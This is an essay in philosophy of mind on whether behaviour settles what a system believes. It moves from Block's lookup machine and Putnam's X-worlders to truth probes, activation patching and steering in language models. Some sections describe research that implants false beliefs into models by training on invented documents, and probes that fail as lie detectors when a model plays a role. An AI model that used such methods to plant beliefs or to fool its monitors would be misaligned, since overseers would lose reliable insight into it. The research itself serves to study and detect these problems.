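The best-known example of a system that behaves correctly but has the wrong internal workings is a machine that Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argued against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason, not being clever. He chose the word "capacity" to make the view harder to refute, since a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, still has that capacity.

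To build the machine, a large team of programmers lists every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's lines are all sensible. They might write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine picks at random one of the listed conversations that begin with A and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

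The machine responds sensibly to anything the judge might type, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Some complained that he was giving "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We stop calling the man a genius when we learn his method, but we do not think we have changed what "genius" means.

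Block accepted that an intelligent system can work differently from people. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds are engineered differently. For example, we might reason directly with English sentences, while the Martians first translate the sentences into a logical notation. He called it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that such Martians are intelligent. His machine shows at most that some kinds of processing are incompatible with intelligence, not that any particular kind is necessary. By the same reasoning, a network does not need to resemble a brain to have beliefs.

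One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 sequences, far more than there are particles in the universe. A branching version that stores one reply to each remark would need fewer, but if the judge types 50 of the 100 sentences, there are still (10^15)^50 = 10^750 branches. Block answered that his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a logically possible example is enough to refute it. Someone could reply that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without needing such a vast number of possibilities. But they would then be conceding Block's main point, because their definition sets a condition on how the system works inside.

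The size of the table matters more when behaviour is used as evidence of how a system works. The weights of Qwen3-0.6B take up about 10^10 bits at 16 bits each, so they cannot contain a separate answer for each of 10^470 texts. If a network of that size answers a wide range of new questions correctly, it must use a more compact method than a table. Putnam considered it a truism that similar behaviour is a reason to suspect similar functional organisation, and Block's machine gives no reason to doubt this about systems that anyone could build.

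Block did not offer the machine as support for functionalism either. Functionalists had faced the objection that a crowd of tiny people inside a robot's head could imitate the organisation of a human mind without producing a mind. Some answered that inner differences don't matter if they never affect behaviour. If Block is right that his machine is not intelligent, functionalists cannot use that answer, because it would imply that the machine is intelligent.

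### Whether the machine's behaviour is at fault

Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but thinks this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. He argues that the example supports a form of behaviourism. On this view, which he finds in Wittgenstein, chaos inside a person's head would not matter to psychology.

A behaviourist could defend this reply by pointing out that the machine does very little with words. People who talk about rain also look out of the window, fetch umbrellas and change their minds when the sky clears. The machine can print "it is raining", but nothing it does connects the sentence with the weather. If using a language includes such connections, the machine's behaviour differs from a speaker's, and the behaviourist can tell the two apart without looking inside the machine.

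This works against a machine that only types, but Block also described a robot. He argued that an intelligent being could have eyes that send its brain pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures of a given size, so there are finitely many sequences of them in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a suitable movement for each sequence. The robot would look out of the window and fetch the umbrella, so its behaviour would include everything that a speaker's does. A behaviourist then has to find some other fault in the behaviour or accept that the robot is intelligent.

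Pelczar accepts that a robot could have beliefs even if its movements were all looked up in a table. In his example, the robot's brain is a computer with a very large workbook of spreadsheets. For every possible sensory input, each sheet lists a movement and the number of the next sheet to open. With only one sheet, the robot would always respond to an input in the same way and could never learn. According to Pelczar, our beliefs are the features of our brains that are primarily responsible for the behaviour we take as a sign of belief. He identifies these features with the ways the brain's outputs depend on its inputs. On this view, a robot whose outputs depend on its inputs in the same ways has the same beliefs.

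The argument depends heavily on the word "primarily". In the coffee robots, the signal that starts the motor is the most direct cause of walking, but that signal depends equally on the belief and the goal, and cannot be identified with either. The features that distinguish the belief from the goal are further inside the robots. Pelczar acknowledges that his opponents could identify beliefs with such inner features, but he thinks they have given no good reason to. He has a better answer to the complaint that the workbook is absurdly inefficient, which is that a wasteful brain might still think, just as a light bulb that wastes energy still gives light.

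Pelczar also imagines a surgeon changing an inner state without changing any output. Suppose some part of your brain is in one state whenever you believe p and in another whenever you believe not-p. You now believe not-p. The surgeon switches the part to its other state and, at the same moment, rewires its connections so that nothing else in your brain changes. Pelczar says you still believe not-p, because the state went with believing p only while the part had its normal connections.

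Functionalists who care about inner organisation can agree with him if, after the rewiring, the new state does everything the old one did. A probe trained beforehand would wrongly indicate that you had changed your mind.

### Beliefs without separate parts

If a functional definition requires each belief to be a separate part of a system, many neural networks may have no beliefs. In 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon trained a small network to classify 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. No weight or group of weights stored only one statement, because each weight contributed to many answers. They trained another network on the same statements plus "fish have eggs", and found no part common to both networks that stored what they had both learned.

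Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that the way their network stored statements conflicts with our ordinary idea of belief. We think a person can lose one belief and keep the rest. We also think one belief can cause an action while another, which would have led to the same action, does nothing. A woman may have two reasons for going to her office, to read her email and to speak to her assistant, but go only because of the email. They thought it made no sense to ask which stored statement had caused their network's answer, since all the statements shared the same weights. They concluded that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily suppose.

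The philosopher Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked at the wrong level. The weights may be hard to divide up, but the hidden units often respond similarly to statements with similar content, and this can reveal separate patterns. Ramsey, Stich and Garon answered a similar suggestion by arguing that patterns of activity last only while the network is processing an input, whereas beliefs persist when nobody is thinking about them.

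Paul Smolensky argued in 1995 that a lasting belief could instead be a property of all the weights together. A tiny example shows how this is possible. A network receives statement P as the numbers (1, 1) and statement Q as (1, −1). It multiplies them by its two weights, adds the results and answers "true" if the total is above zero. With weights of (3, 1), the totals are

P: 3 + 1 = 4

Q: 3 − 1 = 2

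Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight stores P or Q. Subtracting 3 from each weight leaves (0, −2). The total for P falls to −2, but the total for Q is still 2, so the network has lost P and kept Q even though both weights changed. The separation is exact because the numbers for P and Q were chosen so that a change along one does not affect the other. In a larger network, trying to remove one statement will often disturb others.

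This answers the claim that beliefs without separate parts cannot come and go separately. It helps less with the woman's two reasons, because it is not obvious that a property of all the weights can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Another response is to relax the theory. If Lewis's "near enough" is the right standard, people could have beliefs even if they are wrong about how separate those beliefs are, just as stars existed when people were wrong about what they were made of. Stich later gave up the view that mistakes in our ordinary theory show that beliefs do not exist.

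### The unfolding argument

Scientists who study consciousness have had a dispute similar to the one over the four-step argument. Some theories, including integrated information theory, hold that consciousness depends on feedback, in which a system's later states affect parts that acted earlier. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected that, over a limited period, a network without feedback can give the same output as any network with it. Suppose a unit combines each new input with its own previous value for three steps. Three copies of the unit in a row, each passing its value to the next, will give the same output with no loop. Replacing a loop with copies in this way is called unfolding the network.

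Doerig and colleagues argue that experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what subjects report or do. The looped and unfolded networks would give the same reports. Measuring their insides would not show whether they differ in consciousness, because the theory is supposed to establish which inner features matter. They concluded that a theory which calls only the looped network conscious is either false or untestable. Their argument is about evidence and does not imply that the theory is meaningless.

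Naotsugu Tsuchiya and colleagues replied in 2020 that researchers can test such theories on people, who know their own experience, and then extend the best theory to other systems. Marius Usher argued in 2021 that looped and unfolded networks match only in a restricted sense, since they may respond differently to damage. Also in 2021, Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel showed that the problem affects many theories that do not involve feedback. Making consciousness depend entirely on reports does not help either, because no report could then conflict with the theory's predictions.

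The argument is less troubling for claims about belief, because functionalists can say in advance which inner relations to look for. If someone unfolds the switch robot into a separate copy for each hour, each copy of the belief switch passes its setting to the next. The row of copies still responds to the sight of coffee and combines with the goal to start the motor, so a functionalist can say the belief survives the unfolding. If the connection between the fourth and fifth copies were cut, the robot would forget at the fifth hour what it had seen, but it could still remember coffee it saw later.

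## Reading beliefs from activations when behaviour does not show them

A functionalist can specify which inner relations make a state a belief, but that doesn't settle whether a particular system has one. If the system's outputs don't indicate whether it does, the evidence has to come from inside the system. Long before researchers trained probes on neural networks, philosophers used the example of pain to debate whether internal evidence could support a claim about a mind.

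### Polio without the symptoms

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, compared words for mental states with the names of diseases. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. After they discovered the virus that causes it, they concluded that some patients with every symptom had never had polio, because those patients did not have the virus. It is more natural to think that "polio" had always meant the disease normally responsible for those symptoms than that the doctors changed its meaning. If the word had first meant a set of symptoms, a doctor who had earlier said "I believe polio is caused by a virus" would have been wrong, since the symptoms sometimes had other causes, yet it is more natural to think that the doctor was right.

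Putnam concluded that statements about diseases do not translate into statements about symptoms, because "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects". He thought the same of pain, which normally causes wincing and complaint. People might never have acquired the word "pain" if nobody had ever winced, but pain itself could exist without wincing.

The analogy with disease shows that a model could coherently have a belief without the usual behaviour, but a search for the internal cause of that behaviour may still fail. Putnam's definition allows a disease to have three or four separate causes, and the outputs that lead people to say a language model believes something might have a great many. A researcher looking for the model's beliefs could then be looking for a single cause where there are hundreds of unrelated ones.

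### Brain waves that decode into English

Putnam's story begins with "super-spartans", who would describe their agony in a calm and pleasant voice. Their descendants on the X-world suppress even that, and pretend not to know what the word "pain" means. A behaviourist could object that nothing would distinguish X-worlders from people who have never felt pain, so the story is untestable and therefore absurd. Putnam doubted that untestable statements are absurd, but he based his reply on having stipulated only that the two groups behave alike. Scientists could still look for differences in their brains.

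His first suggestion was to look for a spike in electrical activity that accompanies pain in ordinary people. He conceded that this would not convince a behaviourist, because scientists would have checked the correlation only in people who show their pain, and X-worlders may be different.

He then imagined that human brains emit "V-waves", that a fairly simple scheme decodes these into people's unspoken thoughts, and that the same scheme decodes X-worlders' V-waves into coherent English. A spike could have almost any cause, but few processes would produce a wave that decodes into English. There are about 10^143 ways to arrange 100 letters and spaces. Even if 10^50 of them were good English, a random process would produce one of these only once in 10^93 attempts. The decoded sentences match what ordinary people are thinking, so the best explanation for the X-worlders' coherent English is that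 it matches what they are thinking too.

It matters that the decoding scheme is simple, because a sufficiently complicated decoder could turn any signal into English that came from the decoder itself. The activation oracles in AuditBench are language models, so they would probably write fluent descriptions even of random numbers. Their fluency is therefore no evidence about the network they describe, and researchers have to check the content of the descriptions in some other way.

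A behaviourist might still object that nobody has verified the scheme on X-worlders. Putnam answered that astronomers detect cadmium in the sun from lines in the spectrum of sunlight, although they have checked only on Earth that hot cadmium produces those lines. They rely on a large body of physics that fits everything they observe about the sun. Anyone who suggests that different laws apply there has to say what those laws are and show that they explain the observations at least as well.

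New evidence could also count against the decoder. Putnam imagines that X-worlders emit a second kind of wave, which decodes into gloating that the V-waves have fooled the Earthlings and that there was never any pain. Scientists would then doubt that the V-waves revealed anyone's thoughts. Putnam used this case to answer the charge that he had redefined "pain" as a brain state. If evidence could persuade people that X-worlders have the brain state without the pain, then "pain" is not defined as that brain state.

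X-worlders are an easier case than network A in one respect. Putnam also described a super-spartan who converts to our way of thinking and begins to wince like everyone else. If some argument would convert an X-worlder, X-worlders differ in complete behaviour from people who feel no pain, because an argument is an input. No input makes A answer "false". But we can read v from A's activations whether or not such an input exists, so Putnam's reply also works for A, at least as far as testability is concerned.

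### The calibration problem

To build a decoder for an inner state, researchers need examples in which they already know the state. They usually know it from behaviour, or from circumstances in which behaviour and the state should agree. The calibration problem is that they then want to trust the decoder in cases where behaviour and the state differ, and they can't check it in the same way there.

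A probe may track what a network believes, or it may track something else that goes with the belief in all the calibration examples, such as how plausible a statement sounds. If both hypotheses predict the same readings, a perfect score does not change the odds between them, no matter how many examples of the same kind are added.

Several things could justify extending a decoder to new cases. One is how much detail it decodes, which made the V-waves more convincing than the spike. Most truth probes give a single number for each statement, so they are more like the spike. Another is a theory of how the signal arises, like the physics that connects cadmium on Earth with cadmium in the sun. Here researchers have an advantage over Putnam's scientists, because they can calibrate and apply a probe on the same network, with the same weights and only the inputs changed. They can also look for cases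 in which T and C predict different readings, and use facts about the world instead of the network's outputs to settle which reading is correct. A further test is to change the activations and observe the effect.

A behaviourist could accept all of this as advice about evidence. But to maintain that claims about beliefs must predict behaviour to mean anything, they would have to argue that no such extension could ever be reasonable. The example of cadmium in the sun makes that hard to defend.

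### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on language models. An economist can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event would earn them a dollar. A language model cannot receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look inside the network, and propose four standards for belief representations, each of which can be met fully or partly.

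| Standard | What it requires | Whether a test needs the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decoded beliefs are mostly true where the network should have true beliefs | Indirectly, as a reason to expect true beliefs |
| Coherence | Decoded beliefs fit together, and rewording a sentence does not change them | No |
| Uniformity | The same decoding works for different subjects | No |
| Use | The network uses the representation as a belief in producing its output | Yes |

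Accuracy depends on behaviour indirectly. The labels "true" and "false" come from the world, but we suppose that the network has true beliefs because it performs well. Coherence does not require labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a decoder should not report that the network believes both that it is even and that it is not.

Each standard is too weak alone. In any practical set of test sentences, the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online or to match what most people in the West believe. A probe for one of these properties could therefore score well on accuracy, and a probe for what most Westerners believe could also do fairly well on coherence, since those beliefs are fairly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement, since a network might track the truth in a different way for each subject, which would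 make its beliefs hard for researchers to read.

The value v in network A is accurate by construction and could be coherent and uniform, so it could meet the first three standards. But it fails the fourth while A runs normally, because the later layer cancels its effect. Herrmann and Levinstein would probably say that calling v a belief is not very helpful. That is a judgement about whether the word is useful, and it presupposes that we can understand the claim that v meets three of the standards and fails the fourth.

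### Probes and the word "not"

Early truth probes had trouble with coherence. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy for probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", none of which contained negations. Before proposing the four standards, Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. A method by Collin Burns and colleagues, which looks for coherent readings without labels, also proved fragile.

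Later research suggested a reason. Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a network's activations vary along two directions related to truth, one of which works for all sentences while the other reverses when a sentence contains "not". In a simplified version, let t be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. A probe that mixes the two directions gives the reading

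r = g·t + k·t·p

where g and k are the strengths of the general direction and the reversing one. If g is 1 and k is 2, true sentences without "not" get 3 and false ones get −3, so the probe looks excellent. But true sentences with "not" get −1 and false ones get 1, so it is wrong about all of them.

The product t·p is the truth value of the sentence with any "not" removed. A probe with a large k may therefore respond to whether Paris and France belong together, regardless of what the sentence claims about them. That would be information in the network, but not a belief about what the sentence states.

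Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed the two directions through the 32 layers of a Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities got almost all the negated ones wrong. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the probe handled negation well. The earlier failures may therefore show only that the probes used activations from before the network had processed "not".

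It is less clear whether one direction works for every subject. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts worked from fairly early layers onward, but that the truth of an equation such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48, or of a claim about how many cities in a list are in Germany, became readable only in much later layers. Probes trained on simple facts also transferred poorly to tasks with several steps. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions considerably and could improve transfer among the factual tasks.

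*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but generally not to other kinds of task. It describes most pairs of directions as nearly at right angles, though its threshold, a cosine below 0.5, includes any angle above 60 degrees. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better transfer in one Llama model, where probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a standard multiple-choice exam than probes trained on that exam's own questions. These findings could all be correct if networks have a fairly general representation of truth for facts they recall and different ones for results they have to work out. Such representations would only partly meet the standard of uniformity.

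### A truth direction that follows the conversation

A probe's classification of the same statement can also change within a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe now classified false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual.

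This is an example of the calibration problem, because the probe might track either what the model takes to be true or which answer is appropriate for it to give. With no earlier conversation, the appropriate answer is normally the true one. The team therefore trained a new probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to pick out the true answer even when the model was supposed to give the false one.

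They tested the new probe on two conversations that other authors or models had written, but presented them to Gemma as its own. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout, but its readings for questions about the conversation's topic reversed. Training on opposite-day examples had fixed one confusion but not this one, which the training data did not cover.

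Gemma's answers also changed. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The probe therefore did not reveal a true belief behind the false answers, and someone using it as a lie detector would have found no sign of lying.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings went back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A person who argues both sides of a case does not usually change their mind each time they switch sides. The readings also changed much less after the model had written a science-fiction story, where the pretence was explicit.

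The role-playing explanation is plausible, but if the readings follow the role, they may not have measured belief at the start of the conversation either, when the model was in its usual role of a truthful assistant. The experiment does not rule out that another direction stayed constant. The team studied only a few conversations, and because they took the readings after the model had received an answer, they could not easily check whether these activations affect what it says. Herrmann and Levinstein left open whether stability over time should be a further standard. The two-sided argument is a good reason to require some stability, since neither side offered new evidence that would justify changing one's mind and then changing it back.

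### Answers that a model never gives

The chakra probe agreed with the model's false answers. *Inside-Out* looked for the opposite result, in which a probe finds the right answer and the model does not give it. The team defined knowledge by ranking. For each question they compared every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs)

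An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while an internal score can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on roughly 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers. They used three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. Its average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

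For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. When the team added the correct answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one for 9% of all questions.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list had two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The three external scores ranked three, two and five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

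There is a good argument that the information came from the model. The team trained the probe on other questions and took care that these did not give away the test answers, so the probe itself had no facts about Volvo. The result also counts against the most obvious alternative, that the probe measured how readily the model would produce an answer. The probe could have learned to do that, because its correct training examples were answers the model had given as its first choice, but then an answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts would have ranked near the bottom.

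So it is reasonable to say that the model encodes which answer is right, but this doesn't settle whether it "knows" the answer. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that dictionaries and tracks in the snow carry information without knowing anything. On the usual view, knowing something involves believing it, and they argue that a state is a belief only if it is defective when false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not.

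According to Hofweber and colleagues, when a model is trained on text alone, the standard for its inner states is whether they help predict the next word, not whether they are true. Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth part of the standard, so some models may have beliefs. The three models in *Inside-Out* had further training of some kind. But human raters can reward only what they take to be true, so it is not obvious whether the standard such training sets is truth or convincing the raters. Hofweber and colleagues also make belief depend on how a state came about, which neither outputs nor activations would settle.

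The Volvo example suggests a more practical doubt, which is that the probe's ranking falls short of a belief that Volvo Buses makes the B58. *Inside-Out* compares hidden knowledge with having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but people in that state generally recognise the word when someone says it. When the team asked Gemma to judge the answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 98% probability of being correct. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" highest, but gave it a probability of only 46.5%.

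Some behaviour can still reveal the information. The definition covers every external score and every way of phrasing a question, but the study tried only three scores and one phrasing. Asking Llama to judge answers revealed much of what it did not produce by itself. The team also acknowledges that its definition ignores related facts. The word "knows" would be much easier to defend if Gemma could work out from a description of the B58 how many passengers it carries or which dealer to ring for parts.

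### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test how far that belief behaves like a genuine one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims described plausible recent events, and others were plainly absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The team stated the claim in the prompt, edited particular weights, or trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

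The researchers tested whether the model applied the claim in other tasks, whether it kept to the claim under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. For the false claim that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Prompts and documents both led to answers that reflected most of the false claims, but the edited models seldom applied them consistently.

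The two successful methods gave different results under pressure. The team told the models that some of their training had been false and that they should answer according to what they really believed. They also had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns. Models with the claim only in the prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents usually defended it unless it was one of the most absurd. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before answering made almost no difference.

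A standard truth probe did not detect this contrast. It classified most of the false claims as true under both methods, including those that the prompted models soon abandoned. Its readings would have suggested that the prompted models believed those claims, when their behaviour under pressure suggested that they were going along with the prompt. This is not very surprising, given how easily a conversation altered the readings in Gemma.

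*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the methods by training a model on invented documents while showing it the relevant facts in a prompt. The aim was to teach the model to treat facts in its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model still defended the facts less well in argument than separate models trained on each fact. The difference fits Chalmers's suggestion that lasting beliefs would be in the weights, though a model might also defend a claim more firmly just because it has read more arguments for it.

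Slocum and colleagues also tried to build a probe to find the implanted claims. They trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, then added 20 facts they had not implanted to the set. For each of the 60, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before.

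The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of this. Their results therefore do not show that the model secretly disbelieved every claim they detected. True claims were also implanted to make such shortcuts less useful, but the documents about them may have contained fewer words expressing surprise. Similarly, people remember where they learned some of their beliefs, and a brain scan that detected the source would not show that they doubted them.

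For a claim like the one about cakes, the word "believes" is fairly well justified. The model acts on the claim in unfamiliar tasks and defends it when challenged, much like a person who learned to bake from a bad book. But nearly all of that evidence is behavioural. It is more doubtful that the model believes the inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when the team asked it to find the errors in a passage that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A person who did both might have accepted the law for the exercise without believing it.

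## Testing a claim by changing the network from inside

A truth probe shows that a pattern of activations accompanies true statements, but not what the pattern does. To find that out, a researcher has to change the pattern and run the network again.

### Causes and interventions

The philosopher James Woodward set out the best-known theory of such experiments in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his interventionist view, X causes Y if changing X, without disturbing anything else that affects Y, would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but turning the needle by hand does not bring one. If the experiment disturbs something else, that could be what changes Y. Patients may feel better just because they know they have taken a drug, for example, so doctors give a comparison group a pill without the drug.

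Causation is a matter of what would happen under an intervention, even if nobody carries it out or could. The moon causes tides, for example, although no one can move it. Peirce later took the same view of hardness.

On this view, "the network uses this information" means that if someone changed the activations carrying the information, the output would change to match.

### Swapping one inner variable

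Suppose a network is shown two pairs of coloured cards and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this task that uses lists of numbers instead of colours. One way to solve the task, the matching method, is to check whether the first pair matches, store the result as v, and later compare v with the result for the second pair. Another, the copying method, is to store the colour of the first card, c, and do everything else in one later step. Both methods give the right answer to every input, so we cannot tell from outputs alone which one a network uses.

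Activation patching can sometimes show this. The researcher guesses where in the network the stored variable is, and then takes three steps:

1. Run the network on a second input and save the activations at that place.
2. Run it on the main input, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers finish, and compare the output with what each method predicts.

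Let the main input be red, red, blue, green, for which the correct answer is "no".

| Second input | Output if the network stores v | Output if the network stores c |
|---|---|---|
| blue, green, red, red | "yes": v is now "no match", like the second pair | "yes": the first card is now blue, so neither pair matches |
| blue, blue, red, green | "no": v is still "match" | "yes": the first card is now blue, so neither pair matches |

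In the first swap, the correct answer for both inputs is "no", but both methods predict "yes". If the network answers "yes", the patch cannot simply have carried over the second input's answer. Only the second swap distinguishes the methods.

Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. A researcher writes down the algorithm, specifies where the network computes each of its variables, and tries many swaps. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Variables seldom have their own dedicated units, so researchers look for an alignment map. This is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Researchers swap those coordinates, then run the function backwards to get activations. Most allow only linear maps, which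 do little more than rotate the axes.

Steering changes a network's activations without using a second input. If h is the list of activations and d is the direction that goes with some concept, the researcher replaces h with h + αd, where a positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Removing the whole component of h along d is called ablation.

### Whether output under intervention is behaviour

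If a patched network's outputs count as behaviour, two networks that give the same output for every input may still behave differently when patched. The four-step argument would then not apply to them. There is a case for counting these outputs, since a word a network produces after a patch is as public as any other word, and people describe what a patient does during brain stimulation as behaviour.

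The distinction between an input and an intervention is also not sharp. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replaced the list for a country's name with a weighted average of the lists for two countries. No text could produce this average, but the rest of the network ran normally. As the weighting changed, the activations in early layers shifted smoothly. From a little over a third of the way through the network, later activations were close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two. Whether to call the average an unusual input or an intervention seems to be a matter of convention.

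The case against counting such outputs is that the altered network is no longer the system in question. Large enough changes to its weights could turn any network into any other of the same design, so "it would play chess if someone changed its weights" is true of networks that have nothing to do with chess. Outputs under intervention are evidence about the original network only if the intervention is small and targeted. What counts as targeted depends on the network's inner structure, so a behaviourist who accepts these outputs can no longer ignore that structure.

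This seems the better argument, but it does not rescue the four-step argument, because outputs that do not count as behaviour can still be observed, just as activations can.

### Boards that no game could reach

In an early success for interventions, Kenneth Li and colleagues changed an Othello network's moves by altering its representation of a tile. They had trained the network only on lists of moves, so it might have learned just which moves usually follow which, with the board state readable inside it as a by-product.

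Some of the altered boards could not arise from any legal sequence of moves, yet the network's predictions still shifted towards the moves that would be legal on them. The network could not have memorised the right predictions for these boards from games, and no ordinary game could have tested whether the claim held for them.

An internal board is much less than a belief. But the claim that the network uses an internal board predicts specific changes in its output when the board is altered, and Li's team found those changes.

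### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the same approach to concepts that a language model never mentions. To find the activations that go with a particular token (a word or part of a word), they measured how small changes in the activations at each layer would affect the scores of tokens the model might produce at that point or later. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts. This gives each token its own direction, and moving the activations in that direction generally makes the model more likely to produce the token.

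One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The directions showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activations unchanged. For example, if the activations had contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they would now contain 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

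The team repeated this kind of swap on 50 questions with one unspoken step. The answer that suited the new concept ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of "6", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The model therefore seems to work out the animal first and then the number of legs.

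The method also works on plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the team replaced the planned word "fight" with "light" inside the network before the model wrote its second line, the line ended with "morning light". "Coming" had also changed to "morning", so the model had been choosing earlier words to suit the one it planned to end with.

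Some swaps worked less well. In one test, the team used the same swap, such as China for France, in questions about capitals, languages and continents. They did the same with months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap. Number swaps did worst, perhaps because the model uses a different form of numbers when it calculates.

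The experiments also show that a probe can mislead, because most of the activity it reads could have little to do with the answer. For each unspoken concept, the team computed the average difference in activations between texts that implied it and texts that implied other concepts. Only 10 to 15% of the variance in this difference lay along the word directions, but swapping that part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest changed it on 28%, and on only 6% when the team held the word directions fixed.

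### French to one question and Spanish to another

A representation can also matter for one task but not another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" while it processed the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected the change of language when the passage contained a French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" could be read from the activations about equally often in all the tasks, although only some of them depended on it.

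A person's belief that a text is in Spanish affects what they say about it, how they continue it and what surprises them. In the model, the swap changed only the first of these, so it would be misleading to say that it made the model believe the passage was French. A functionalist could say that the model has two states that each play part of the role of a belief. The standard of use that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed therefore needs a qualification, because a network may use a representation as a belief for only some purposes.

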